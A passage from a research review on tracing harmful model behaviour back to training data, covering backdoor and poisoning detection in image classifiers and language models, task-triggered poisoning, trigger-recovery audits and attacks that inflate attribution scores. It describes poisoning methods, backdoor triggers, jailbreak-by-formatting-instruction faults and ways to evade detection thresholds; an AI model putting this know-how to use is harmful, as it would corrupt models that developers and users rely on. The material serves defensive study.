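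Shan and colleagues report precision above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% across all the attacks they tried. They also designed four countermeasures an attacker might use against the tracing and found the system robust to them. On the same kind of problem, Lin and colleagues got similar precision but often much lower recall. But the two studies used different attacks and different numbers of poisoned examples, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods.

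Later work applies this approach to federated learning, in which many participants train one shared model on data they keep to themselves. The defender can't inspect that data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) therefore trace a misclassification to the participants who caused it. They argue this is needed because defences that act during training often fail when participants' data differ greatly or when many participants are malicious.

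### Searching before any error appears

A developer who wants to find a backdoor before anyone uses it has no misclassified input to start from. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that finding the backdoor is then impossible without some assumption about the attack or the data, because a trigger is just another feature of the images.

Two examples from ImageNet support this. In the first, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels alone. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the network more likely to label it "cat". The altered training pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it is unclear what a detector should have flagged. In the second, the researchers left the training data unchanged. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else still made the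 network label it "tennis ball", because of the kind of pictures that have that label in ImageNet.

Every existing defence relies on an assumption, often unstated, that an attacker can try to violate. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the network's internal features, or that the trigger is small. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data, which isn't true of some clean-label attacks.

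Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. To measure strength, they train many models on random subsets. Let g(k) be the average output on examples that have the feature, from models whose training subset contained exactly k other examples with it. The strength of the feature is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

which is how much one more example with the feature helps the model with the rest. One more picture of a rare breed of dog helps a lot with other pictures of that breed, while one more picture with sky in it hardly helps at all. For a backdoor to work, the output on inputs with the trigger has to rise a long way over a small number of planted examples, so its strength must be high somewhere.

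The method needs no observed error because it uses the training examples as queries for one another. It looks for a group whose members strongly support one another. This mutual support is also what hid poison from the leave-one-out test. The method then deletes the examples that contain the strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this works under their assumption and report that a faster approximation was effective against a variety of standard attacks.

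The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data is well chosen, because an attacker who weakens the trigger to hide it behind a natural feature also weakens the attack. The natural feature would then make a better trigger. But clean data also has a strongest feature, so if nobody has planted anything, the method could delete a rare and useful kind of image. A developer therefore still needs some reason to suspect an attack before using the method.

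It also takes a lot of computation. The researchers trained 100,000 models to illustrate the definitions on CIFAR-10 with a red square in 1% of the images. This would take about 20 days on one processor at the 17 seconds per model that Ilyas and colleagues reported for such runs.

### Influence that collapses

*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested EK-FAC, a better influence-function approximation than the one that found 2 of 20 poisoned images. Grosse and colleagues had earlier applied EK-FAC to large language models. On some attacks, it gave high scores to nearly all the poisoned images, but also to thousands of clean ones.

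Their own method, Δ-Influence, keeps EK-FAC but changes the query. It takes one misclassified test image, gives it a random label and distorts it, for instance by blurring, rotating or recolouring it. It then measures how much each training image's influence score changes. The scores of poisoned images fall consistently, which the researchers call influence collapse, while those of most clean images barely change or fluctuate without a pattern. The method repeats this with several distortions and flags a training image if its score falls by more than a set amount under all, or all but a few, of them.

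Saturation probably explains much of the collapse. If the model gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99, putting a different label on the query changes the derivative of the loss with respect to the attacker's raw label score from −0.01 to +0.99. A training image that pushes the model towards the attacker's label therefore changes from slightly helpful to very harmful. The same would happen to some clean images from the attacker's class, so changing the label alone should flag too many images.

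The tests support this. For a patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, changing only the label found 97.5% of the poisoned examples at 4.0% precision. Distorting only the image found 68.9% at 14.4% precision, and doing both found 99.1% at 17.6% precision.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on ResNet18, a standard network. One places a patch in the corner of an image, and another spreads a faint trigger across the whole image. The third is the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues. Each attack altered 500 images in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, the patch attack altered 350 images and the other two altered 125 each.

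| Attack | EK-FAC, precision | EK-FAC, recall | Δ-Influence, precision | Δ-Influence, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, faint trigger | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient matching | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, faint trigger | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, gradient matching | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |

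To catch the 500 images with the faint trigger on CIFAR-10, EK-FAC flagged about 17,000 images, a third of the training set, while Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800. Retraining without the images flagged by Δ-Influence brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. The best two of the five other methods, EK-FAC and a defence that clusters the network's internal features, each achieved this in three cases.

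Δ-Influence therefore improves on plain EK-FAC and several older detectors. The comparison did not include GAS or Poison Forensics, so it is unclear whether Δ-Influence improves on them too. GAS deleted at most 0.5% of the clean data in its own tests, while Δ-Influence usually deleted several per cent, but the two were tested on different attacks.

The cut-offs came from a search over several values on validation data, but a defender facing an unknown attack has no labelled poison for tuning them. The paper also doesn't test an attacker who knows the defence. Such an attacker could design a trigger that survives blurring and rotation, but this might not be enough, since the defence relies mostly on the changed label to detect poison.

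### How much poison has to go?

Deleting part of the poison weakens some attacks much more than others. The faint trigger kept working until nearly all of the altered images were gone. The corner patch was easier to disable, and its success rate fell as Li and colleagues found more of the poison.

In the gradient-matching attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, about 97 out of 500, but retraining without the flagged images eliminated the error. When the researchers instead deleted the other 80.6% of the poisoned images, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that only a few of the poisoned images caused the error. If so, a method can miss most of the poisoned images and still find the ones responsible.

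The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because at a precision of 3.3% the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, while the comparison set contained none. Clean images that resemble the target may have helped the attack, or removing them may have changed the model enough to break the attack. Deleting only the 97 poisoned images in the flagged set would have shown whether the clean images mattered. The second experiment does show that the attack didn't need most of the planted images.

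The results also depend on which image is used as the query. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image. The method found 8.4% of the poison, and the attack kept working. Planted images in this attack needn't resemble one another, so having one doesn't help much in finding the others. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using ten misclassified images instead of one raised the precision for the patch attack from 49% to 67%.

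Once a developer has a list of suspected examples, the surest repair is to retrain from scratch without them. After the gradient-matching attack, the retrained CIFAR-10 network reached an accuracy of 91.0%, compared with 92.2% when the researchers deleted only poisoned images, so removing clean images by mistake probably lowered accuracy by about one point. The loss is larger when more clean images are removed. For the patch attack on Imagenette, the retrained network reached 79.7% with Δ-Influence's list and 68.7% with EK-FAC's.

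Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen examples from a finished model without full retraining. Li and colleagues compared four of them on the examples flagged by Δ-Influence. Catastrophic forgetting, which continues training on the remaining data so that the model forgets the flagged examples, removed the attacks about as well as retraining did and preserved accuracy. SCRUB, which raises the loss on the flagged examples, and SSD, which weakens the parameters most associated with them, also removed the attacks but reduced accuracy, because most of the flagged examples were clean. The fourth method, BadT, failed to remove the poison.

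## Can harmful behaviour in a language model be traced to the data behind it?

A poisoned image classifier gives a wrong label, but a poisoned language model gives a wrong answer that may run to several paragraphs, and most of the words have nothing to do with the fault. An influence score for the whole answer can therefore mostly reflect its subject or length. Researchers usually test tracing on fine-tuning data, where they can easily plant a fault and know which examples carry it.

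### Comparing internal states

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted a backdoor in a set of 5,000 instructions with answers. In 250 of them (5%), they put the trigger "TY" before the instruction and changed the sentiment of the answer. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the set, and each then showed the planted behaviour on more than 99% of new instructions with the trigger. The task was to start from one answer showing this behaviour and find the 250 examples.

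The method that Li and colleagues propose, representation gradient tracing (RepT), works with hidden states instead of parameter gradients. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes for each token. RepT takes two lists from one layer and joins them:

$$h(z)=\left[\,H_{\text{last prompt token}}\,,\ \nabla_H L_{\text{first answer token}}\,\right],\qquad \text{score}(z,z_q)=\cos\big(h(z),h(z_q)\big)$$

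The first list is the hidden state H at the end of the prompt, when the model has read the whole instruction. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state at the start of the answer, which shows how that state would have to change to make the answer more likely. To choose the layer, RepT finds the point where the hidden states of neighbouring layers differ most, and uses the last layer if no point stands out. The two lists take up 14 kilobytes per example. TracIn's gradients took up 8 megabytes, even though the models had been fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters.

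For Llama 2 7B, the table gives the share of top-ranked examples that were poisoned. In a second test, the 250 planted examples were answers to harmful requests. A random ranking would score 5% in every case.

| Method | Backdoor, top 10 | Backdoor, top 250 | Harmful answers, top 10 | Harmful answers, top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 5.3% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| TracIn | 3.8% | 6.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% |
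| LESS | 12.1% | 7.2% | 90.4% | 24.0% |
| RepT | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The gradient methods did little better than chance on the backdoor, with similar results for the other two models. A poisoned example differs from a clean one only in its trigger and the tone of its answer, so its gradient mostly reflects content that clean examples share. RepT uses the model's state at the two positions where a learned trigger should matter most. It was less accurate when Li and colleagues pooled all the tokens instead.

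The influence function scored only 0.1% on harmful answers, far below chance, which suggests a systematic error. The loss was averaged over each answer's tokens, which Li and colleagues found gives short answers the largest gradients. Short harmless answers may therefore have ranked above the harmful ones. LESS uses cosine similarity, which removes the effect of gradient size, and nine of its first ten results were correct.

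A third test combined poisoning with fact tracing. Li and colleagues mixed 100 false statements into 900 ordinary examples, for instance giving silver the symbol for sodium, Na. The models repeated the silver error on 80% to 87% of related questions. Between 94% and 98% of RepT's top 100 examples were planted, compared with 39% to 53% for the best gradient method. The gradient methods did much better here than on the backdoor, perhaps because all the false answers share one wrong word.

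These tests measure how many planted examples a method recovers, and Li and colleagues did not check whether deleting the examples RepT picked would remove the behaviour. The harmful-answer test used ordinary instructions as the clean data. In DATE-LM, comparing hidden states became much less accurate once the candidates included refusals of harmful requests, and RepT may have the same weakness. RepT's use of fixed token positions could be another weakness, since poison that affects only the middle of a long answer may leave little trace at the first token.

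### Why influence functions failed

The same team had already tested influence functions on fine-tuned language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They mixed 20 harmful examples with varying numbers of harmless ones and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the mixtures. They then compared RepSim, which only compares hidden states, with three ways of estimating influence. The table shows the results for Llama 2. Coverage is the share of the harmful examples that a method placed in its top 20.

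| Harmful share of data | Best influence method, top result correct | RepSim, top result correct | Best influence method, coverage | RepSim, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 97.5% | 65.5% | 97.9% |
| 25% | 52.5% | 97.5% | 33.8% | 49.7% |
| 8% | 7.3% | 97.7% | 14.3% | 51.3% |

At the lowest share, the best influence method's first result was right about as often as a random pick. For a query about insider trading, one method's top result was advice on recycling paper, while RepSim's gave instructions for identity theft. RepSim almost always got the first result right but missed half of the harmful examples, and on Mistral 7B its coverage was only 16%. A developer could not remove all the harmful data using RepSim alone.

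Influence functions also did badly at finding examples with the same trigger as the query. When the data contained a single trigger, their first result was right 72% to 82% of the time. With five different triggers, this fell to between 16% and 43%, while RepSim stayed above 95%. Influence functions did well on arithmetic, where the task was to find training problems of the same type.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for the failures. Two are known weaknesses of the formula. The inverse Hessian can only be roughly approximated for a model this large, and fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum of the loss. The third reason, which they consider the most fundamental, is that influence functions are defined through changes in the parameters, and these need not change the model's behaviour.

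The query's gradient in the formula is meant to bridge that last gap by converting a change in the parameters into a change in the loss on one fixed answer. But a training example could make that exact wording less likely and still make the model more willing to comply.

Schioppa et al. (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do*, argue that an estimate of one example's influence loses its predictive power as training continues, because two training runs with slightly different data drift apart even without any randomness. They also found that a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples could correct a model's mistakes. Influence scores can thus help repair a finished model even when they poorly predict the effects of retraining.

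Li and colleagues suspect that earlier successes with language models came from favourable case studies, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because they did not test EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues had used to study pretraining data. The simplest of the three methods they did test is a plain dot product of gradients, with the same sensitivity to the length of the answer. LESS's good start on harmful answers suggests that part of the failure comes from scaling, which is easy to fix. But LESS also failed on the backdoor, so scaling can't explain all of the failure.

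### A fault in OLMo 2's preference data

Planted faults are convenient to study but may be unrealistically easy to find. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found a fault that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, one of Ai2's open models, refuses many harmful requests, but it sometimes complies if the request ends with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 requests of this kind, the 7-billion-parameter version gave a harmful response 7.6% of the time, whereas an earlier checkpoint almost never did.

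The fault appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a late stage of training. Each DPO example is a prompt with two responses, one accepted and one rejected, and training makes the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. OLMo 2's DPO dataset contains 378,341 such pairs. Its developers collected responses from 20 language models, had GPT-4o grade them, and accepted the highest-graded response. In some pairs about harmful requests, the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused.

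Xiao and Aranguri trace the fault by comparing directions in the model's hidden states. For each pair d, they average the hidden states over the tokens of each response and subtract:

$$v_d=\bar a(\text{accepted})-\bar a(\text{rejected})$$

The vector $v_d$ is roughly the direction in which the pair pushes the model. They compute a second vector for the change in behaviour by subtracting the hidden states for the earlier checkpoint's refusal from those for the later checkpoint's harmful response. Both vectors use the earlier checkpoint's hidden states. They average the second vector over 150 prompts that show this change to get a probe, then rank all the pairs by the cosine between $v_d$ and the probe. Adding the probe to the earlier checkpoint's hidden states made it comply with up to 29% of harmful requests that had a formatting instruction, but had little effect on requests without one.

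They then deleted the highest-ranked pairs, or exchanged the accepted and rejected responses within them ("Switched" in the table), and repeated the DPO stage. The table gives the rate of harmful responses afterwards. The language-model judge ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched |
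|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Language-model judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the probe's top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%, and switching those pairs cut them by 78%. Switching random pairs cut harmful responses by 35%, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the 78% reduction. Switching lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, while removal left it unchanged.

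With only 3,000 pairs removed, the gradients and the judge did better than the probe. Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the probe works better at scale and that gradients become noisy further down the ranking, but the evidence is weak. LESS's result worsened from 3.1% to 5.8% when the number of removed pairs rose from 12,000 to 30,000, and the reported margins of error cover only the choice of test prompts. The random removals suggest that two DPO runs on the same data might differ by a point or two.

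Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge. The comparison excludes the search for the 150 prompts, which LESS also needed. For that search, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 candidate prompts and sampled at least 100 responses to each.

Some of the 20 source models contributed far more of the top-ranked responses than others. When Xiao and Aranguri removed all the data from the four most over-represented models, harmful responses fell to 2.3%, or to 1.2% with a variant that compares each pair with the 150 prompts individually. A developer may find it easier to remove all of a source model's data than to judge 378,341 pairs one at a time.

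They also found the fault without looking for it. They compared the change in the model's responses to random user prompts with the vectors of random training pairs, then grouped the prompts and pairs that matched. One group concerned bold headings and another long replies to greetings. A third contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, and the pairs that rewarded compliance. A person still had to read the groups and recognise which one was a problem.

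### Safety lost to ordinary examples

The bad pairs in OLMo 2's data look bad to anyone who reads them, but fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when every example looks harmless. In *Follow the Gradient* (October 2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, chosen by their gradients, made a model comply with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for 100 examples chosen at random.

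Their method, SimpleLoRIF, is a cheap form of gradient similarity. It compresses each layer's gradient to a table of 32 by 32 numbers and then approximates the table by the product of two lists, u and v, of 32 numbers each. The similarity of two examples is the sum over layers of

$$(u\cdot u')\,(v\cdot v')$$

so the tables never have to be rebuilt. SimpleLoRIF leaves out the Hessian and uses only the last four blocks of the model. With a model of 600 million parameters and eight H100 processors, it indexed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a widely used fine-tuning set, in about an hour. At that rate the 365 million passages of C4 would take 16 days, if they were of similar length.

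Reddy and colleagues first tried the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the harmful answers as queries and scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance. The Mistral result is impressive because neither kind of example mentions anything in the harmful answers, but the Qwen result is too weak to pick out individual examples.

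They then scored each Tulu 3 example for similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses from another dataset, removed the 20% with the highest scores, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. The table shows how often an attack called GCG succeeded afterwards. GCG searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model comply. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

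| Removed from Tulu 3 | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% chosen by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% chosen by an earlier gradient method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| 20% chosen by SimpleLoRIF | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

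The paper's headline reduction of up to 22% is a relative figure for Qwen, where the attack success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points, from 47.7% to 37.0%. For a second attack, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation, the success rate fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on general, mathematical and medical tests mostly stayed about the same. The reductions in attack success are moderate but consistent, and the comparison with random removals makes it unlikely that they come merely from training on less data.

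These results don't show that any particular example was harmful. SimpleLoRIF removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets devoted to harmful requests, twice the average rate, and one removed example that Reddy and colleagues print is a plain refusal. SimpleLoRIF probably confused some refusals with unsafe responses, as gradient methods did in DATE-LM. The models still became safer, so removing the other examples must have more than offset the loss of these refusals.

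Reddy and colleagues also found that simple requests to write a function were over-represented among the examples the method removed, as were mathematics examples that contained a failed attempt to run Python code. They suggest that short, direct answers may teach a general habit of compliance. Retraining with only those examples removed would test this.

### Measuring the effect of 125 Wikipedia edits

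People can also influence a model on purpose without poisoning it. The Pro-Animal Wikipedians, a group of volunteers, add sourced material about animal welfare to Wikipedia articles, for example on supermarkets' egg-buying policies. *Small edits, large models* examines 125 of their edits on 115 pages.

In the TrackStar part of the study, the researchers paired 36 animal-welfare sections with 36 other sections from the same articles and ranked them with Llama 3.1 8B. On questions about animal welfare, 68% of the top five results were sections the group had edited. On other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, the share was 52%, about chance.

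For the MAGIC part, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 of the edited sections and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. In all five training orders, the ten most influential texts for the animal-welfare questions were edits by the group. Edits with specific commitments and dates tended to rank highest. The researchers also trained one model on the edits and another on the random passages. The first had a perplexity of 8.4 on the animal-welfare text and the second 12.4. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.)

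These results show, unsurprisingly, that text about animal welfare affects how a model predicts text on the same subject. The random passages were about other subjects, so MAGIC's comparison can't separate the effect of the volunteers' wording from the effect of the topic. The description of the perplexity test also suggests that the models were tested on the text they were trained on, although the abstract describes it as held-out. In a real pretraining corpus, 125 edits would compete with everything else written about the same companies. The study's claim that the campaign shapes how language models handle these topics is plausible, but nobody has yet traced a deployed model's answer to one of the edits.

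### From 5,000 examples to 365 million

RepT's near-perfect results come from a dataset in which one example in 20 was poisoned. An attacker who poisons a pretraining corpus needs roughly the same number of documents however large the corpus is, as Souly and colleagues found, so the poisoned share can be tiny. Suppose a detector finds all 250 poisoned examples and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. Its precision then depends on the size of the dataset:

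| Dataset | Examples | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepT's backdoor test | 5,000 | 5 | 98% |
| OLMo 2's preference pairs | 378,341 | 378 | 40% |
| Tulu 3 | 939,343 | 939 | 21% |
| English C4 | 365 million | 365,000 | 0.07% |

The detector is equally good in every row. To reach even 50% precision on C4, it could wrongly flag only about one clean passage in 1.5 million. In RepT's backdoor test on Llama 2, an average of 0.5 of the 4,750 clean examples appeared in the top 250, which is an error rate of about 0.01%. At that rate, its precision on C4 would be about 0.7%, but nobody knows whether the rate would stay the same. A web corpus contains many more kinds of text than a set of instructions, including some that resemble the poison by accident.

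A developer who only wants to remove the poison can delete all 365,250 flagged passages. They make up 0.1% of the corpus, a far smaller share than Reddy and colleagues deleted from Tulu 3. Finding out who planted the poison is harder, since only about one in 1,460 flagged passages is poisoned. But if the poisoned passages share a trigger phrase, an investigator who recognises one of them can find the others with an ordinary text search.

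### When the bad output or the data is missing

To trace poisoned examples, an investigator needs a known bad output to use as the query and access to the training data to search for its source. Xiao and Aranguri relaxed the first requirement by grouping changes in behaviour, and Reddy and colleagues did so by using unsafe responses from another dataset. Both teams still needed the training data and knew roughly what a bad output would look like.

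*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack whose bad outputs are easy to overlook. The attacker picks a whole task, such as writing a poem from a title, and makes the model include a chosen name, place, animal or year in its answers. The task itself is the only trigger. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on a mix of ten poisoned examples and 1,000 clean ones.

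On the poem task, the planted content appeared in 39% of answers on average across all settings. In the most effective setting for each model, it appeared in more than 70% of answers for 11 of the 12 models, and in 91.5% for the most affected model. On other tasks, it appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on average, and scores on standard tests barely changed. A user who asked for a single poem and got one that mentioned Guatemala would have no reason to suspect an attack.

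The experiment helped the attacker by leaving the targeted task out of the clean data, so the ten poisoned examples were the only examples of that task used in fine-tuning. Clean poems in the training set would probably have weakened the effect. A person checking the data might also have noticed some of the poisoned examples, because when the attacker planted one fixed word, that word appeared in capitals.

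An organisation that downloads a fine-tuned model usually can't check the data it was trained on. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) presents an audit for this situation that needs only the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its base model, including the probabilities of the most likely next tokens.

The audit begins with a list of 141 candidate tasks. For each task, it gives both models the same prompts and partial answers and measures how much their next-token predictions differ. The three tasks with the largest differences go on to the next stage, because fine-tuning changes a model most on the tasks it trained on. Harmless fine-tuning does this too, so a large difference alone doesn't show that the fine-tuning was harmful.

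The audit then samples many answers to these three tasks from both models. It looks for a phrase of one to six words that keeps appearing in the fine-tuned model's answers, never appears in the base model's answers, and isn't just repeated from the prompt. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers, the audit reports the model as poisoned and names the task and the phrase.

Sun and colleagues tested the audit on 216 poisoned models from two families, with 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples each. They report that it detected strong attacks more reliably than weak ones and raised few false alarms on clean models. The audit's 60% threshold makes this almost inevitable. A planted name that appears in 40% of poems is a successful attack by most standards, but it falls below the threshold. An attacker could instead plant a category. If each poem mentions one of seven Central American countries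 and all seven are equally common, every poem is poisoned but no country appears in more than about 14% of them. The audit also depends on the attacked task being on its list.

Auditors may not have the base model either. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and does not know whether anything is wrong. An attacker might have deleted the poisoned data, or the developer might have published only the weights. Hughes and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, for testing such audits. In some, adding "pls" to a harmful request makes the model comply.

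They tried to recover the triggers in two ways. The first used GCG and two related methods to optimise a string of tokens until the model misbehaved. This never recovered the planted trigger, but found strings that break down a model's refusals in general, which exist for clean models too. The second tried about 24,000 single tokens in turn to see which most often produced the bad behaviour. This found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

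The second test was easier than a real audit, because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. An auditor could try every token in a model's vocabulary, but trying every phrase is much harder. There are 576 million ordered pairs of 24,000 tokens, and one of the planted triggers was a longer phrase, "the year is 2027". Hughes and colleagues also found that some backdoored models had become unusually easy to manipulate with other strings, which gives an auditor a reason to suspect a model without knowing its trigger.

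An auditor who recovers a trigger can produce the harmful output at will. If the developer still has the training data, that output can serve as the query for tracing the behaviour back to training examples.

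## Can attribution scores themselves be manipulated?

An attacker who plants poisoned examples wants their influence scores to stay low. Other people may want high scores for their own data, or want someone else's scores to change. If a developer pays for training data according to influence, a higher score means more money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel et al., 2026) describes a conflict of interest between working authors, who want to earn as much as they can, and the companies that distribute their work, which want to keep as much as they can. Some creators care more about reputation, which also depends on who gets the credit.

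Attribution scores can determine who is blamed for a fault in a model, which gives a supplier of bad data a reason to want a low score. Developers also use the scores to decide which examples to keep, so anyone who can change the scores can affect the next model.

### A supplier who alters the data

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who regularly updates a model and pays the people who supply its training data. For each example in a private test set, the developer pays a fixed amount to the suppliers of the 100 training examples with the highest scores. A dishonest supplier can slightly change real examples before handing them over. They can't see the other suppliers' data, the test set, the model's parameters or anyone's scores. But the developer keeps most of the old data in each update, so what the supplier learns about the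 old model mostly holds for the new one.

The Shadow Attack is designed for a supplier who knows how the developer trains the model and can get similar data. The supplier trains stand-in models on that data, then adjusts their own examples until they score highly on those models. The score is the plain dot product of gradients, which is quick to compute. The developer may use a different scoring method, so the attack works only if both methods give high scores to similar examples.

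The Outlier Attack needs only the old model's predictions. It exploits the fact that unusual training examples tend to get high influence scores, which Koh and Liang had noticed in their own attacks. The supplier changes an example slightly until the old model gives the correct label a low probability. The example then has a high loss and usually a long gradient, which raises scores that depend on gradient length. Changing the label would also raise the loss, but a mislabelled example would probably count as harmful, and the developer could spot it more easily.

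The developer computes the scores on a new model trained on the altered examples. Wang and colleagues prove that this retraining has little effect on the scores when the loss has a single lowest point and meets some other conditions. If one of n training examples is altered, retraining then changes the influence scores only by an amount on the order of 1/n, in addition to the direct effect of the alteration. Deep networks don't meet these conditions, so the evidence for them comes from experiments.

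The table gives the supplier's share of the payments after the attack, as a percentage of the share the same examples would have earned unaltered. A value of 200% means the share doubled. The paper's abstract describes inflation "by at least 200%", which would mean the share at least tripled. Data Shapley is the Shapley value applied to training examples.

| Data and model | Scoring method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
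|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 456.1% | 643.9% |
| Smaller digits dataset, small network | Data Shapley | 286.2% | 194.6% |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 417.0% | 596.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 217.3% | 185.2% |
| Shakespeare, small language model | TRAK | – | 262.9% |

In the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, the supplier provided 100 of 11,000 images. On CIFAR-10, the Shadow Attack raised the supplier's share to 206.3% of its original value even when the stand-in models were smaller than the developer's. With more training data, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 161.5%, the lowest in the paper. On a set of 60,000 images, the attack increased the share twentyfold, but only from 0.09% to 1.81%.

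Random changes of the same size had almost no effect on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%. The OutlierAttack raised it to 1.76%, so more than a third of the attack's gain on CIFAR-10 may not depend on how the supplier chose the changes.

The altered images look almost the same as the originals, but the altered text probably doesn't, because the attack replaced 15 characters in each passage and the passages seem to have been only 64 characters long. The text result shows that TRAK scores for a language model can be inflated, but not that a supplier could inflate them unnoticed.

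### A trainer who alters the model

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) describes an attack by the model's trainer, who may be working with one of the data suppliers. The trainer doesn't change the training data or the test set, and the influence calculation is honest. Instead, the trainer looks for a model with similar accuracy that produces the influence scores they want. Such models exist because different parameters can fit the data almost equally well while giving different examples the most influence.

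In the targeted version, the trainer picks a training example and adjusts the model's parameters to raise that example's score and lower the scores of every example ranked above it. The trainer limits how far the parameters can move to protect the model's accuracy. Yadav and colleagues tried this with 50 random targets on each of three image datasets, using linear classifiers on top of features from a large network. The table shows how often the target reached first place.

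| Dataset | Accuracy of honest model | Success with accuracy loss of at most 3 points | Best success rate | Accuracy loss at best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 92.2% | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 94.9% | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

Simply giving the target more weight in training never got it to first place. Examples that already had very high or very low scores were the easiest to promote. The trainer also knew which test images would determine the scores. With other test images the target's rank got worse, so the attack worked better when a lower place was enough. (By the sign of the paper's formula, the top-ranked examples are those that raise the test loss, but the same approach could presumably push scores either way.)

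Some examples can't reach the top of the ranking whatever the trainer does. Suppose one training example is identical to the only test example, and another has the same label but exactly opposite features. In logistic regression, giving the identical example more weight always helps on the test example, and giving the opposite one more weight always hurts, so their scores have opposite signs for every possible model. If examples are ranked by how much they help, the opposite example can never outrank the identical one, and it can't enter the top k if the training set contains k copies of the identical one. This proves that such cases exist, but real datasets may contain few of them, and the failed attacks in the table may have other causes.

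The untargeted version changes scores without favouring any particular example. It applies to a method for making models fairer, which uses one model's influence scores to reweight the data for a second. The manipulator multiplies all the first model's parameters by a positive constant. In logistic regression with two classes, this changes the model's confidence but not its predictions, so its accuracy stays the same.

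The attribution scores change because of saturation. Suppose the model gives raw scores of 2 and −2 to the correct labels of two examples, so it gets the first right and the second wrong. The labels' probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12, and the sizes of the loss derivatives are 0.12 and 0.88. Multiplying the parameters by 5 changes the raw scores to 10 and −10 and the sizes of the derivatives to 0.00005 and almost 1, so the first example now has hardly any influence.

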